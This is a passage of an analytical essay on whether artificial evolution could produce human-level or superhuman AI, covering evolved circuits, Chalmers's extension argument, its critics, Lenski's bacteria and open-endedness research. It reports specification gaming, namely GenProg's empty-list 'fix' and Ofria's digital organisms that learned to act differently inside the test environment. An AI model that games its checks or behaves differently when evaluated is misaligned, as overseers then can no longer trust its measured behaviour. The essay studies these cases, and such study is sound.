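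Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They gave weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and the waves were stable enough over the two milliseconds the test measured to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had supplied one.

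Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways just as hard to foresee. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, with or without the soldering iron, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order.

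The story has become a popular illustration of the claim that people won't be able to understand superintelligent machines, but Bird and Layzell did work out where the radio's signal came from. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* argues that evolution will probably design the first such machine and leave people as puzzled as the two researchers were. It describes the radio's output as a reliable wave, almost indistinguishable from that of an ordinary oscillator, but the signal was weak and erratic. The researchers couldn't explain the successful oscillators, though. Swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find didn't oscillate.

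Bird and Layzell think that restricting the search would make the evolved circuits easier to understand, but would also give up the advantages of unconventional designs. An engineer who needs to know how a product works can therefore often narrow the search and accept that loss. Evolved designs are also sometimes familiar. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that several evolutionary programs arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented.

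### Passing the test without doing the task

The radio got its score without being an oscillator. According to Lehman and colleagues, digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often because they selected for something other than what they intended.

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scoring each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Unlike Hillis's sorting program, this one was useless, and anyone who read the code could have explained it. Both programs would have passed tests of that kind.

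The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a more troublesome case while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to prevent mutations from making them reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

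Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment, but reproduction rates still rose. The organisms randomly performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by measuring reproduction in the normal environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

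Ofria's measurements were accurate in both versions of the test, but they didn't predict what the organisms would do outside it, because selection had acted on the difference between the two settings. The organisms didn't need to plan or to know they were being tested. More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Ofria had to work out what the organisms were doing before he could change the rules.

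### Are evolved systems harder to read than trained ones?

Evolved designs can be tangled. Thompson's circuit was full of feedback loops and had no obvious modules, although he pointed out that nothing in his set-up had favoured modules. But Hillis has said in another interview that nature works much more like an engineer than people suppose, building modules that affect one another only in limited ways.

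*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved neural network with a gradient-trained one that produced exactly the same output. The evolved network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took the position of a point and gave its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. The software then altered the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons. The site set no target picture, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

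The researchers rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They gave a second network the same layout, started it with random weights, and trained it with gradients to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical. Every neuron in these networks has a value at each point in the image, so the researchers could display each neuron's activity as a picture and compare how the two networks built up the skull.

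In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons handled the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides did not match until the final layer, and the earlier layers held a patchwork of irregular shapes. Varying one weight in the bred network could open and close the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying single weights only distorted the picture. A butterfly from the same site gave similar results. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the patterns inside the trained copy as asymmetric and unrelated to the butterfly's main structures.

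Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network developed. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps in the skull's ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and every later change built on it. Gradient training optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in the process favored finding symmetry first.

So evolution does not always produce the messier network, but this does not show that evolved minds would be easy to understand. Each of these networks draws only one picture, and the people who did the selecting like symmetry. When researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, the networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the absence of a target matters more than the choice between evolution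 and gradient descent.

Two later studies provide mixed evidence. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. A resulting skull network was less fragmented internally than the gradient-trained one, but it did not divide neatly into features such as eyes and a mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient training can also produce well-organized networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

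An evolutionary search for human-level intelligence would probably select for high scores on a set of tests. It would then be more like Thompson's experiment, or the runs with fixed targets, than like people browsing for pictures they enjoy, so there would be little reason to expect the systems it produced to be easier to understand than today's neural networks.

### Readable code

When a language model writes the variations, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the candidates are programs in an ordinary programming language, often with sensible names and comments. This makes them easier to interpret than a string of 1,800 bits, but Hillis could also read his evolved program and still did not understand how it worked.

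*FunSearch*'s developers presented the readability of its programs as one of the method's main benefits. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines the packing rules FunSearch found and disputes this, using a stricter standard under which a method is interpretable only if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. According to the study, someone reading the evolved rules probably could not have predicted that they would beat Best Fit, the standard rule. For example, the behaviour of one rule changes at a threshold of 21, a number that appears nowhere in its code. The study also notes that later researchers have not tried to reuse the knowledge the rules supposedly contain.

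*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to the view that people can understand evolved programs. Its researchers used AlphaEvolve to find programs that imitate how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They consider these programs interpretable because the code is readable and uses concepts from psychology and game theory. But they drew their conclusions from the simplest programs that fitted the data well rather than the best-fitting ones, and they treat the mechanisms in those programs as hypotheses about the players.

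Readable code is sometimes only the start of an explanation. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how mathematicians looked for large hypercubes, the many-dimensional relatives of the cube, inside networks that link the possible orderings of n objects. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than their earlier attempts and seemed to work for every n. They then had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning, even though they were experts in the subject and had only one short program to study. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which presents a tool for steering this kind of search, describes many of its tool's expected users as scientists who can judge the ideas in their own field but may need help connecting them with the generated code.

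Readable code would help even less if the evolved program were a procedure for training a neural network. People could read all of the code and still know very little about the billions of weights it produced.

### How much knowledge goes into the test?

The main objection to the idea that we could evolve a mind without understanding it is that designing the fitness test and the environment still requires understanding. The hardware experiments show how much thought this can take. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the test measured only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. Even with the better test, he had to adjust the scoring so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would get zero. Otherwise such circuits formed a local peak that the search couldn't escape.

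Layzell's first attempts also failed, because oscillation is extremely unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors. He got the search started by rewarding any strong output, even noise. This provided the partial credit that a search needs, but it also allowed a radio to score well.

Engineers contribute knowledge throughout the process, too. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from natural selection above all because intelligent people direct it. Engineers' understanding of their systems is far from perfect, but they can predict what many changes will do. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, a paper from 2000, holds that evolutionary methods can save engineers some thinking when making local improvements to a design, but have no special advantage in long, deliberate design projects. It argues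 that the conditions that make adaptation work so well in nature do not hold in engineering design.

Applied to intelligence, the objection is that giving partial credit requires knowing which abilities are steps toward a general mind, and that this knowledge would already be a large part of a theory of intelligence.

The best reply is that a person can know what a thing should do without knowing how to make it. Hillis told his computer what he wanted to accomplish, but not how. In a story from Lehman and colleagues, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could never invent even a table. He wrote tests for whether an object had a flat top, stayed upright under a load and was light enough to carry, without telling the computer about legs. The search produced a table with four legs, one with a small heavy base, and one with a flat base and a weight inside. Someone built one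 of the evolved tables, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades.

A defender can add that nobody designed the test that produced human beings. But natural selection operated across a whole planet for billions of years. Engineers who want a faster, smaller search have to choose better tests, which requires some of the knowledge that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

The reply works well for tables and tones, whose purpose is easy to state, but only partly for intelligence. People can recognize a correct proof or a working program without a theory of the mind that produced it, and they can reward progress on such tasks. Writing down everything else they want is much harder. In another of the stories, a search for the structure of underground rock found layouts that scored very high on a standard geological measure. An expert said that nobody with even the smallest experience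 of seismic data could take them for a solution. The measure left out things that geologists know but never have to state.

That expert and Ofria both had to understand the results well enough to see that a high score was wrong. The expert did not need to know how the search had arrived at its layouts, and Ofria did not need to trace every instruction in his organisms. Builders of an evolved mind would also need people who could recognize when a high score was wrong, though they could do without a theory of intelligence and perhaps without an explanation of their machine.

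## Is there anything special about human level?

Suppose a search has produced a candidate that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the fourth premise, the same process will go on to produce machines better than the best people. There is no example of this in nature, so support for the premise has to come from an argument about the method, or from evidence about brains and other kinds of machine.

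### The extension argument

Chalmers argues from the method. He calls a way of making intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and so make more intelligent systems. His argument has three steps:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

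By "soon" he means within decades. He says the second and third steps follow from his definition, so the argument depends on the first. But the third step is slightly less secure than he suggests. His "AI" need only match an average person, while his "AI+" must beat the most intelligent one, and the definition guarantees only some improvement. A method that people could improve until it produced a fairly good mind instead of an average one would count as extendible without reaching AI+. The gap is much smaller for a machine that can already match people across nearly all tasks.

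Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers does not count it as an extendible method, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because once a simulated brain behaves like the original, simulating it more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Engineers could run the simulation faster or alter it, but those would be different methods of extending intelligence.

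He does count artificial evolution, along with machine learning and direct programming. His one-sentence case for evolution is that soon after people evolve an AI, they will probably be able to improve the algorithm and run the process further. This relies on an analogy with computer products in general, which are soon replaced by better ones.

Evolution differs from reproduction alone as a route to greater intelligence because it adds selection. Having a child does not select for cleverer offspring, whereas a breeder who chose the cleverest parents in every generation would be extending the method. Selection also kept working at every earlier level on the way from worms to people. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Because of the observation selection effect, we would see it whether or not selection could keep raising intelligence above human level.

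### Extending a search that has reached its goal

Running a search for longer helps only if the fitness test still distinguishes better candidates from worse ones. A search for a string of a hundred ones cannot improve once it has found that string. Likewise, a search that scored candidates by how closely they matched people would stop improving at human level. Getting past that level therefore depends on the test as well as the algorithm, and it is hard to write a test for abilities that no person has.

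The form of the candidates can also set a limit. Thompson's search chose settings for a hundred cells of a chip, so it could never have produced a circuit that needed two hundred. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, argues that built-in assumptions often speed up learning but cap the performance a system can reach, and that extra computation can't remove the cap. To raise it, someone has to loosen the assumptions, or the search has to loosen them itself, as Picbreeder's did when it added neurons to its networks.

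The word "easily" in Chalmers's definition may also be hard to satisfy, because a search that had only just reached human level might have used all the computing its builders could get. If it had taken ten years, with a month for each of its 120 generations, doubling the number of generations would take another ten years, which is slow but within the decades that Chalmers allows.

Luck matters less for getting beyond human level than for reaching it. If the builders needed a billion attempts to get past a hard step, they can start from the one that succeeded. They would need such luck again only if there is another hard step above human level, and nobody knows whether there is one.

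In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers grants that worries about complexity and selection effects are serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He rests the case for human-level AI mainly on brain emulation, a method he considers not clearly extendible. He answers that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method. They might, but evolution may then play no part in reaching or passing human level.

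### Ceilings and local peaks

Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. People might already be about as intelligent as anything can be. They might be on a local peak, with no easy path to anything better. Or more intelligent minds might be possible but beyond people's power to create. He doesn't find any of these very plausible.

He argues that physics and the theory of computation limit intelligence, but that there is little reason to think human brains are close to those limits. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach them so recently. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a discussion with Dennett, Chalmers estimated that there have been about a hundred billion human minds and called them "just the tiniest corner" of the possible ones. That makes it likely that better minds exist, but not that a search can reach them. The needle problem was much harder to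 search than the counting problem, even though both had the same number of possible strings.

His first answer to the local peak is that a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, which gives it as many possible paths upward. Suppose that every small change had a one in a million chance of being an improvement, independently of the others. A circuit with 1,800 bits would probably have no single flip that improved it, while a network with seven billion weights would have about seven thousand improving changes. Large systems do have this advantage, but the chance of improvement would fall over time because selection uses up the easy improvements first.

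His second answer is that designers can use what he calls "hill-leaping", which means seeing a promising region some distance away and jumping to it instead of climbing step by step. A blind search can't do that. The language models that propose changes in systems such as AlphaEvolve can make longer jumps than random mutation, but what they learned from people helps guide those jumps. So this reply applies more to engineering in general than to evolution.

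The idea that people can't create anything cleverer than themselves is a weaker objection to evolution than to design. Hillis's evolutionary search produced a sorting program better than any he could write. If there is a limit here, it is more likely to be what people can test than what they can invent.

### How far is "beyond"?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott claimed in *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) that no extendible methods exist unless P = NP. That would mean a computer could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it could quickly check, which McDermott thought was probably false. However, his proof uses a demanding definition of an extendible method, which requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to some larger size in a class that includes the hardest cases.

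Machines can beat people without finding perfect solutions. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, where provably perfect play would need an impossibly large search, but good approximations give very strong play with a tiny fraction of the computation. McDermott reportedly accepted this answer to his theorem when other defenders of the argument put it to him.

He also made the simpler objections, in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit and that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that his later argument, about a series of machines that each build a better one, sets a minimum size for each improvement. He said that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the step just past human level.

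Suppose the first extension makes a machine 10 percent more intelligent than the best human, the next adds 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on forever. Compounded, these gains would make the machine only about 21 percent more intelligent than the best human. The extension argument would then be sound, but machines would never far surpass people.

A much ruder critic, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, heard Chalmers speak in New York and complained, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he had defined none of his levels of AI. Pigliucci also thought the phrase "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attached to every premise, reduced the argument to "X is true unless something proves it isn't". The 2010 paper deals with both complaints by defining the levels and restricting defeaters to things that stop people or machines from using an ability they have,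 such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

Pigliucci's point about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. He held that anyone who makes a novel claim must give positive reasons for it, and Chalmers offers very little on why evolution in particular should be extendible. Pigliucci also accused him of confusing natural and artificial selection. The difference matters because an engineer's search requires someone to decide what counts as better, which natural selection does not.

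Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, and they made up for it with far more people and money.

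Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In an evolutionary search, the bottleneck is likely to be the time each test takes.

Fast growth can also end without much warning. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

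None of this counts against a modest step past human level, which is all the extension argument is meant to establish. To argue for a step far beyond human level, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence let him design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is poor evidence about how much greater intelligence would help later. Many people of the time may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Chalmers conceded in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he had no conclusive argument for going far beyond human level.

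His fallback argument was that even if machines could not think better than people, greater speed and numbers might be nearly as good. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If that being were a group of human-like minds, each would have to run about 160 million times as fast as a brain, and signals could not cross a computer quickly enough for that. But a machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would still be formidable.

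### The limits of a brain

A ceiling at exactly human level would be a strange coincidence, because much of what limits the human brain has nothing to do with thinking. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts, so an ancestor with a bigger brain needed more food. The world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, as much as 500 million brains. If Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation is right, the chips need about seventeen times as much power as a brain for the same amount of computation, but engineers can supply far more power than our ancestors could get from food.

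Birth sets another limit, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. A newborn's brain has less than a third of its adult volume. Biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply matters more, but neither limits a data center. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and optical fibre is more than a million times as fast. Genewein and colleagues add that people can copy a digital mind together with everything it has learned, give it more working memory, move it to better hardware, and let many copies share their experience.

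The timing of human evolution supports the same conclusion. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about seven million years ago, and brains in our lineage have roughly tripled in volume since. If selection raised intelligence gradually, the first species to build a civilization would probably be one that had only just become clever enough. McDermott, despite his doubts about Chalmers's argument, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible.

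That short period also seems to have brought a very large gain in ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how temperature is related to pressure. The reply considers the gap between a chimpanzee's brain and a human one to be similar but much larger. If one more round of changes to an ape's brain achieved so much, returns were not falling steeply just below human level, and it would be odd if they collapsed right at that level.

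People in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today, but they lacked the knowledge that later generations built up. Accumulated knowledge may also explain some of the gap between people and chimpanzees, since language lets people pass on what they learn. A machine that has read most of what people have written already has this advantage and can't gain it a second time, so the next improvement to its design might add much less than the brain changes that separated our ancestors from other apes.

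The history of the brain can also support a more pessimistic view. As our ancestors became more intelligent, they needed more food and had harder births and longer childhoods. Brains reached roughly their present size several hundred thousand years ago and have grown little since. Perhaps these biological burdens stopped the growth, in which case machines can keep improving. Or perhaps extra intelligence was bringing smaller and smaller benefits, in which case machines may run into the same problem. We can't tell from fossils which explanation is right, because they preserve the volume of a brain but not how useful a slightly better one would have been.

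Some of the disadvantages of greater intelligence would remain if evolution ran on a computer. A larger network needs more computation, and a mind with more to learn needs longer to develop, so each candidate would take longer to test. If each test took two months instead of one, a ten-year project could run 60 generations instead of 120. Biology gives good reason to doubt that human level is a ceiling, but much less reason to think that going higher will take little time or computation.

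### One machine or many

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They think it "unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near human intelligence", at least for groups of AIs working together. Their terms differ from Chalmers's. They use "AGI" to mean a machine about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", or superintelligence, to mean one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

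The qualification matters because Genewein and colleagues think a single machine might get stuck. One reason is what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. The researchers imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would arrive at general relativity. A machine that did invent new concepts would have to test them with experiments, which can't run at the speed of a computer.

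Progress in 2026 counts against a strong version of the barrier. Genewein and colleagues themselves mention an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. No person had proved either result. But people had posed both problems, so the proofs don't show that AI can invent a new concept, as people did with force.

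An evolutionary search that begins with the language models of 2026 gets a head start from human concepts, but it may also inherit their limits. Creatures evolved from scratch in a simulated world would have neither the head start nor the inherited limits.

Groups of AIs might surpass human level even if no single AI did. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, which combines yearly gains from better chips (1.5×), more spending (2.5×) and more efficient algorithms (3×). Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. That could be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

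A commenter on the forum thread *rebooting the singularity* objects that running two copies is not like hiring two researchers, because researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, while the copies are identical. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. An evolved population might do better because its members differ from the start. But selection keeps reducing those differences, so keeping the population varied would require rewarding variety as well as high scores.

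They also leave open how quickly returns diminish. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before, even exponential growth in computing will produce only steady progress. They suspect improvement could also stall for lack of tests that work above human level.

### What the trend in trained systems shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of how AI has progressed as it approached human level and, in some fields, passed it. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by roughly 14 points a year since 2024.

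So there is no sign of a plateau. A barrier at human level would not necessarily appear as a single sharp bend in the index, because the index does not mark human level and models do far better than people on some tests and worse on others. But if machines ran into serious difficulty whenever they caught up with people, progress should have slowed in one field after another. Genewein and colleagues report that models have instead been reaching the top of benchmarks more and more quickly.

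The same figures fit Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the index has risen by 14 points a year, then each 14-point gain has taken about ten times as much effective compute as the one before. How severe the diminishing returns are depends on how much ability each point represents. An index of this kind doesn't show whether 14 points near the top of the scale represent as much extra ability as 14 points lower down, or several times as much.

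The trend is good evidence for one of Chalmers's claims, that people can keep extending machine learning once it works. Developers have done so repeatedly, with more computation, new kinds of training and better algorithms. The trend is much weaker evidence about evolution, because these models learned mainly through gradients and from an enormous record of human thought. Between models, engineers also studied what had gone wrong and changed the method. A process of variation and selection left running on its own would have none of this help, and many experiments in artificial evolution have stopped improving long before they produced anything like a mind.

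## Do evolving systems keep improving or stall?

Anyone who proposes leaving an evolving population running assumes that it would keep improving. Researchers call a process that keeps producing new things "open-ended". Life on Earth is the standard example, and people have been trying to reproduce its open-endedness on computers since about 1990.

### New, and possible to learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term an exact meaning. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, programs or aircraft designs. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) stand for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

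- They are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stopped learning at time t would always have something harder to predict further ahead.
- They are learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Change alone does not meet this definition. A television showing random static never repeats itself, but once an observer has learned that the static is random, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of static, the observer is surprised again, but having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help them predict the next one.

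Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but could learn nothing from them, while an aerospace student could learn a great deal. If evolved machines became too complicated for people to learn from, the process would stop being open-ended for human observers, even if the machines were still improving. The definition also doesn't require improvement, so a system that kept inventing surprising but learnable board games could meet it without ever producing a better thinker. The fourth premise requires a process whose products also become more capable.

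### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best evidence on whether selection runs out of improvements comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve separate populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which amounts to about 6.6 generations a day. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. To measure fitness, they grow evolved bacteria and a reference strain in the same flask and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's.

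Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. If w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations, the curves are

levelling off: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The first curve can never rise above 1.70, while the second rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. To see which one better predicted later evolution, the researchers ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, as the other three were unsuitable for the standard test.

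| Generations | Measured gain in fitness | Power law | Levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

All nine populations were still improving, on average slightly faster than the power law predicted. This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.70, but it can't rule out a higher one.

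Even without a ceiling, progress can become extremely slow. According to the power law, fitness rose by about 46 percent in the first 10,000 generations and by 1.7 percent between generations 50,000 and 60,000. It would reach twice the ancestor's level after about 290,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, and four times the ancestor's level after about 420 million generations, or some 170,000 years.

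*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces this pattern from two causes. A beneficial mutation helps a bacterium less if it is already fit. Lineages with different beneficial mutations also compete, and they can't combine their advantages because these bacteria reproduce without sex.

The three fittest populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original. The least fit of the nine also gained the least, only 2.5 percent over the last 20,000 generations, although a less fit population should have had more room to improve. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it had got stuck in a poor part of the fitness landscape.

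The biggest surprise came in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to eat citrate. The liquid had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it under these conditions. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes how the bacteria multiplied until the liquid became visibly cloudier. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by 60,000 generations. It is a better example of novelty than the fitness curve, which researchers could predict accurately from the first 20,000 generations alone.

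The experiment is still running. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after a move between universities, and had passed 82,500 by November. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the older competitions, measuring fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point.

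Higher fitness in these competitions also doesn't make the bacteria better in every way. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. An AI that evolved by beating rivals could likewise get better at winning without getting better at much else.

### Tierra, Avida and POET

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying errors supplied the mutations. Ray set no fitness test, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Soon there were parasites of 45 instructions, which could reproduce only by using their neighbours' copying code. Some hosts became resistant, and other programs evolved to take processor time from the parasites.

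Ray tracked the lengths of the programs in Tierra and the ways they exploited one another. After an early burst of innovation, most changes were variations on what had already evolved. Tierra favoured short programs because they were quicker to copy. In a study published in 2003, Russell Standish removed that advantage and measured complexity directly. He found that the programs grew longer but no more complex.

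Avida, a later system that Charles Ofria helped to create, rewards programs with extra processor time for useful calculations. In a 2003 experiment by Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues, programs could earn rewards for nine logical operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, because selection no longer preserved the simpler operations that programs could build on. The experiment showed that a particular complex ability could evolve if there were rewards along the way. But the list of rewards also set a limit, because a program that could do all nine operations had no harder one to be rewarded for.

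*A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* reports a similar slowdown in simulated cells that had to keep the concentrations of two chemicals steady. Most of the fitness gain came in the first several thousand generations. The researchers describe a plateau but can't rule out slight growth even after about 5,000 generations. This caution matters because a levelling-off curve fitted to early data underestimated how much the bacteria would later improve.

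POET, a 2019 system, evolves tasks together with the agents that solve them. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, each paired with an obstacle course of gaps, stumps and rough ground. The system makes small changes to the courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains the walkers on them. It periodically tries walkers on one another's courses, and what a walker learned on one course sometimes lets it solve another. Some walkers eventually mastered courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not solve.

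Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a human observer because mutation produces courses that are unpredictable but resemble the ones they came from. But they expect it to plateau once the walkers can handle every course the system can generate. In 2020 POET's developers enabled it to generate much more varied terrain. They counted the new courses that were neither trivial nor impossible when they appeared and that a walker later solved. The count levelled off for the original system but was still rising for the new one when the runs ended.

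AdA, a Google DeepMind agent trained with reinforcement learning instead of evolution, ran into the same kind of limit. It trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, and the software kept choosing the tasks from which the agent could learn most. New abilities started to level off after about a month. A larger agent and a larger set of tasks both led to broader abilities, so the limit came at least partly from the size of the agent and its world.

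### Local peaks and endless climbs

The simplest theory of stalling is that a population climbs to a local peak and stays there. Selection can make this more likely by removing the variety that might have led elsewhere. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that on rugged landscapes, which have many peaks and valleys, mutation rates usually evolve to be too low for the best long-term adaptation. A lower rate protects offspring from harmful mutations now, while the benefit of crossing a valley comes only later, if at all.

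Another obstacle is that a population may not reach a peak in any feasible time, even if an uphill step is available at every point along the way. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). He used a standard model with n genes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on K other genes. If K is 0, the genes act independently, as the digits did in the counting problem, and any climb is short. If K is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number above zero. Even the shortest path from these points therefore grows exponentially with the number of genes.

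That proof covers populations that climb one mutation at a time. For other kinds of evolution, including those with sex, larger mutations or random drift, Kaznatcheev assumes, as most computer scientists do, that a certain class of search problems has no fast general solution. If that assumption holds, no evolutionary process can reach a peak in feasible time on every landscape of this kind.

Even a single peak with a short path to it may be out of reach in practice. Kaznatcheev describes landscapes where fewer than n uphill steps would lead to the top from any starting point. But a population that takes uphill steps at random needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

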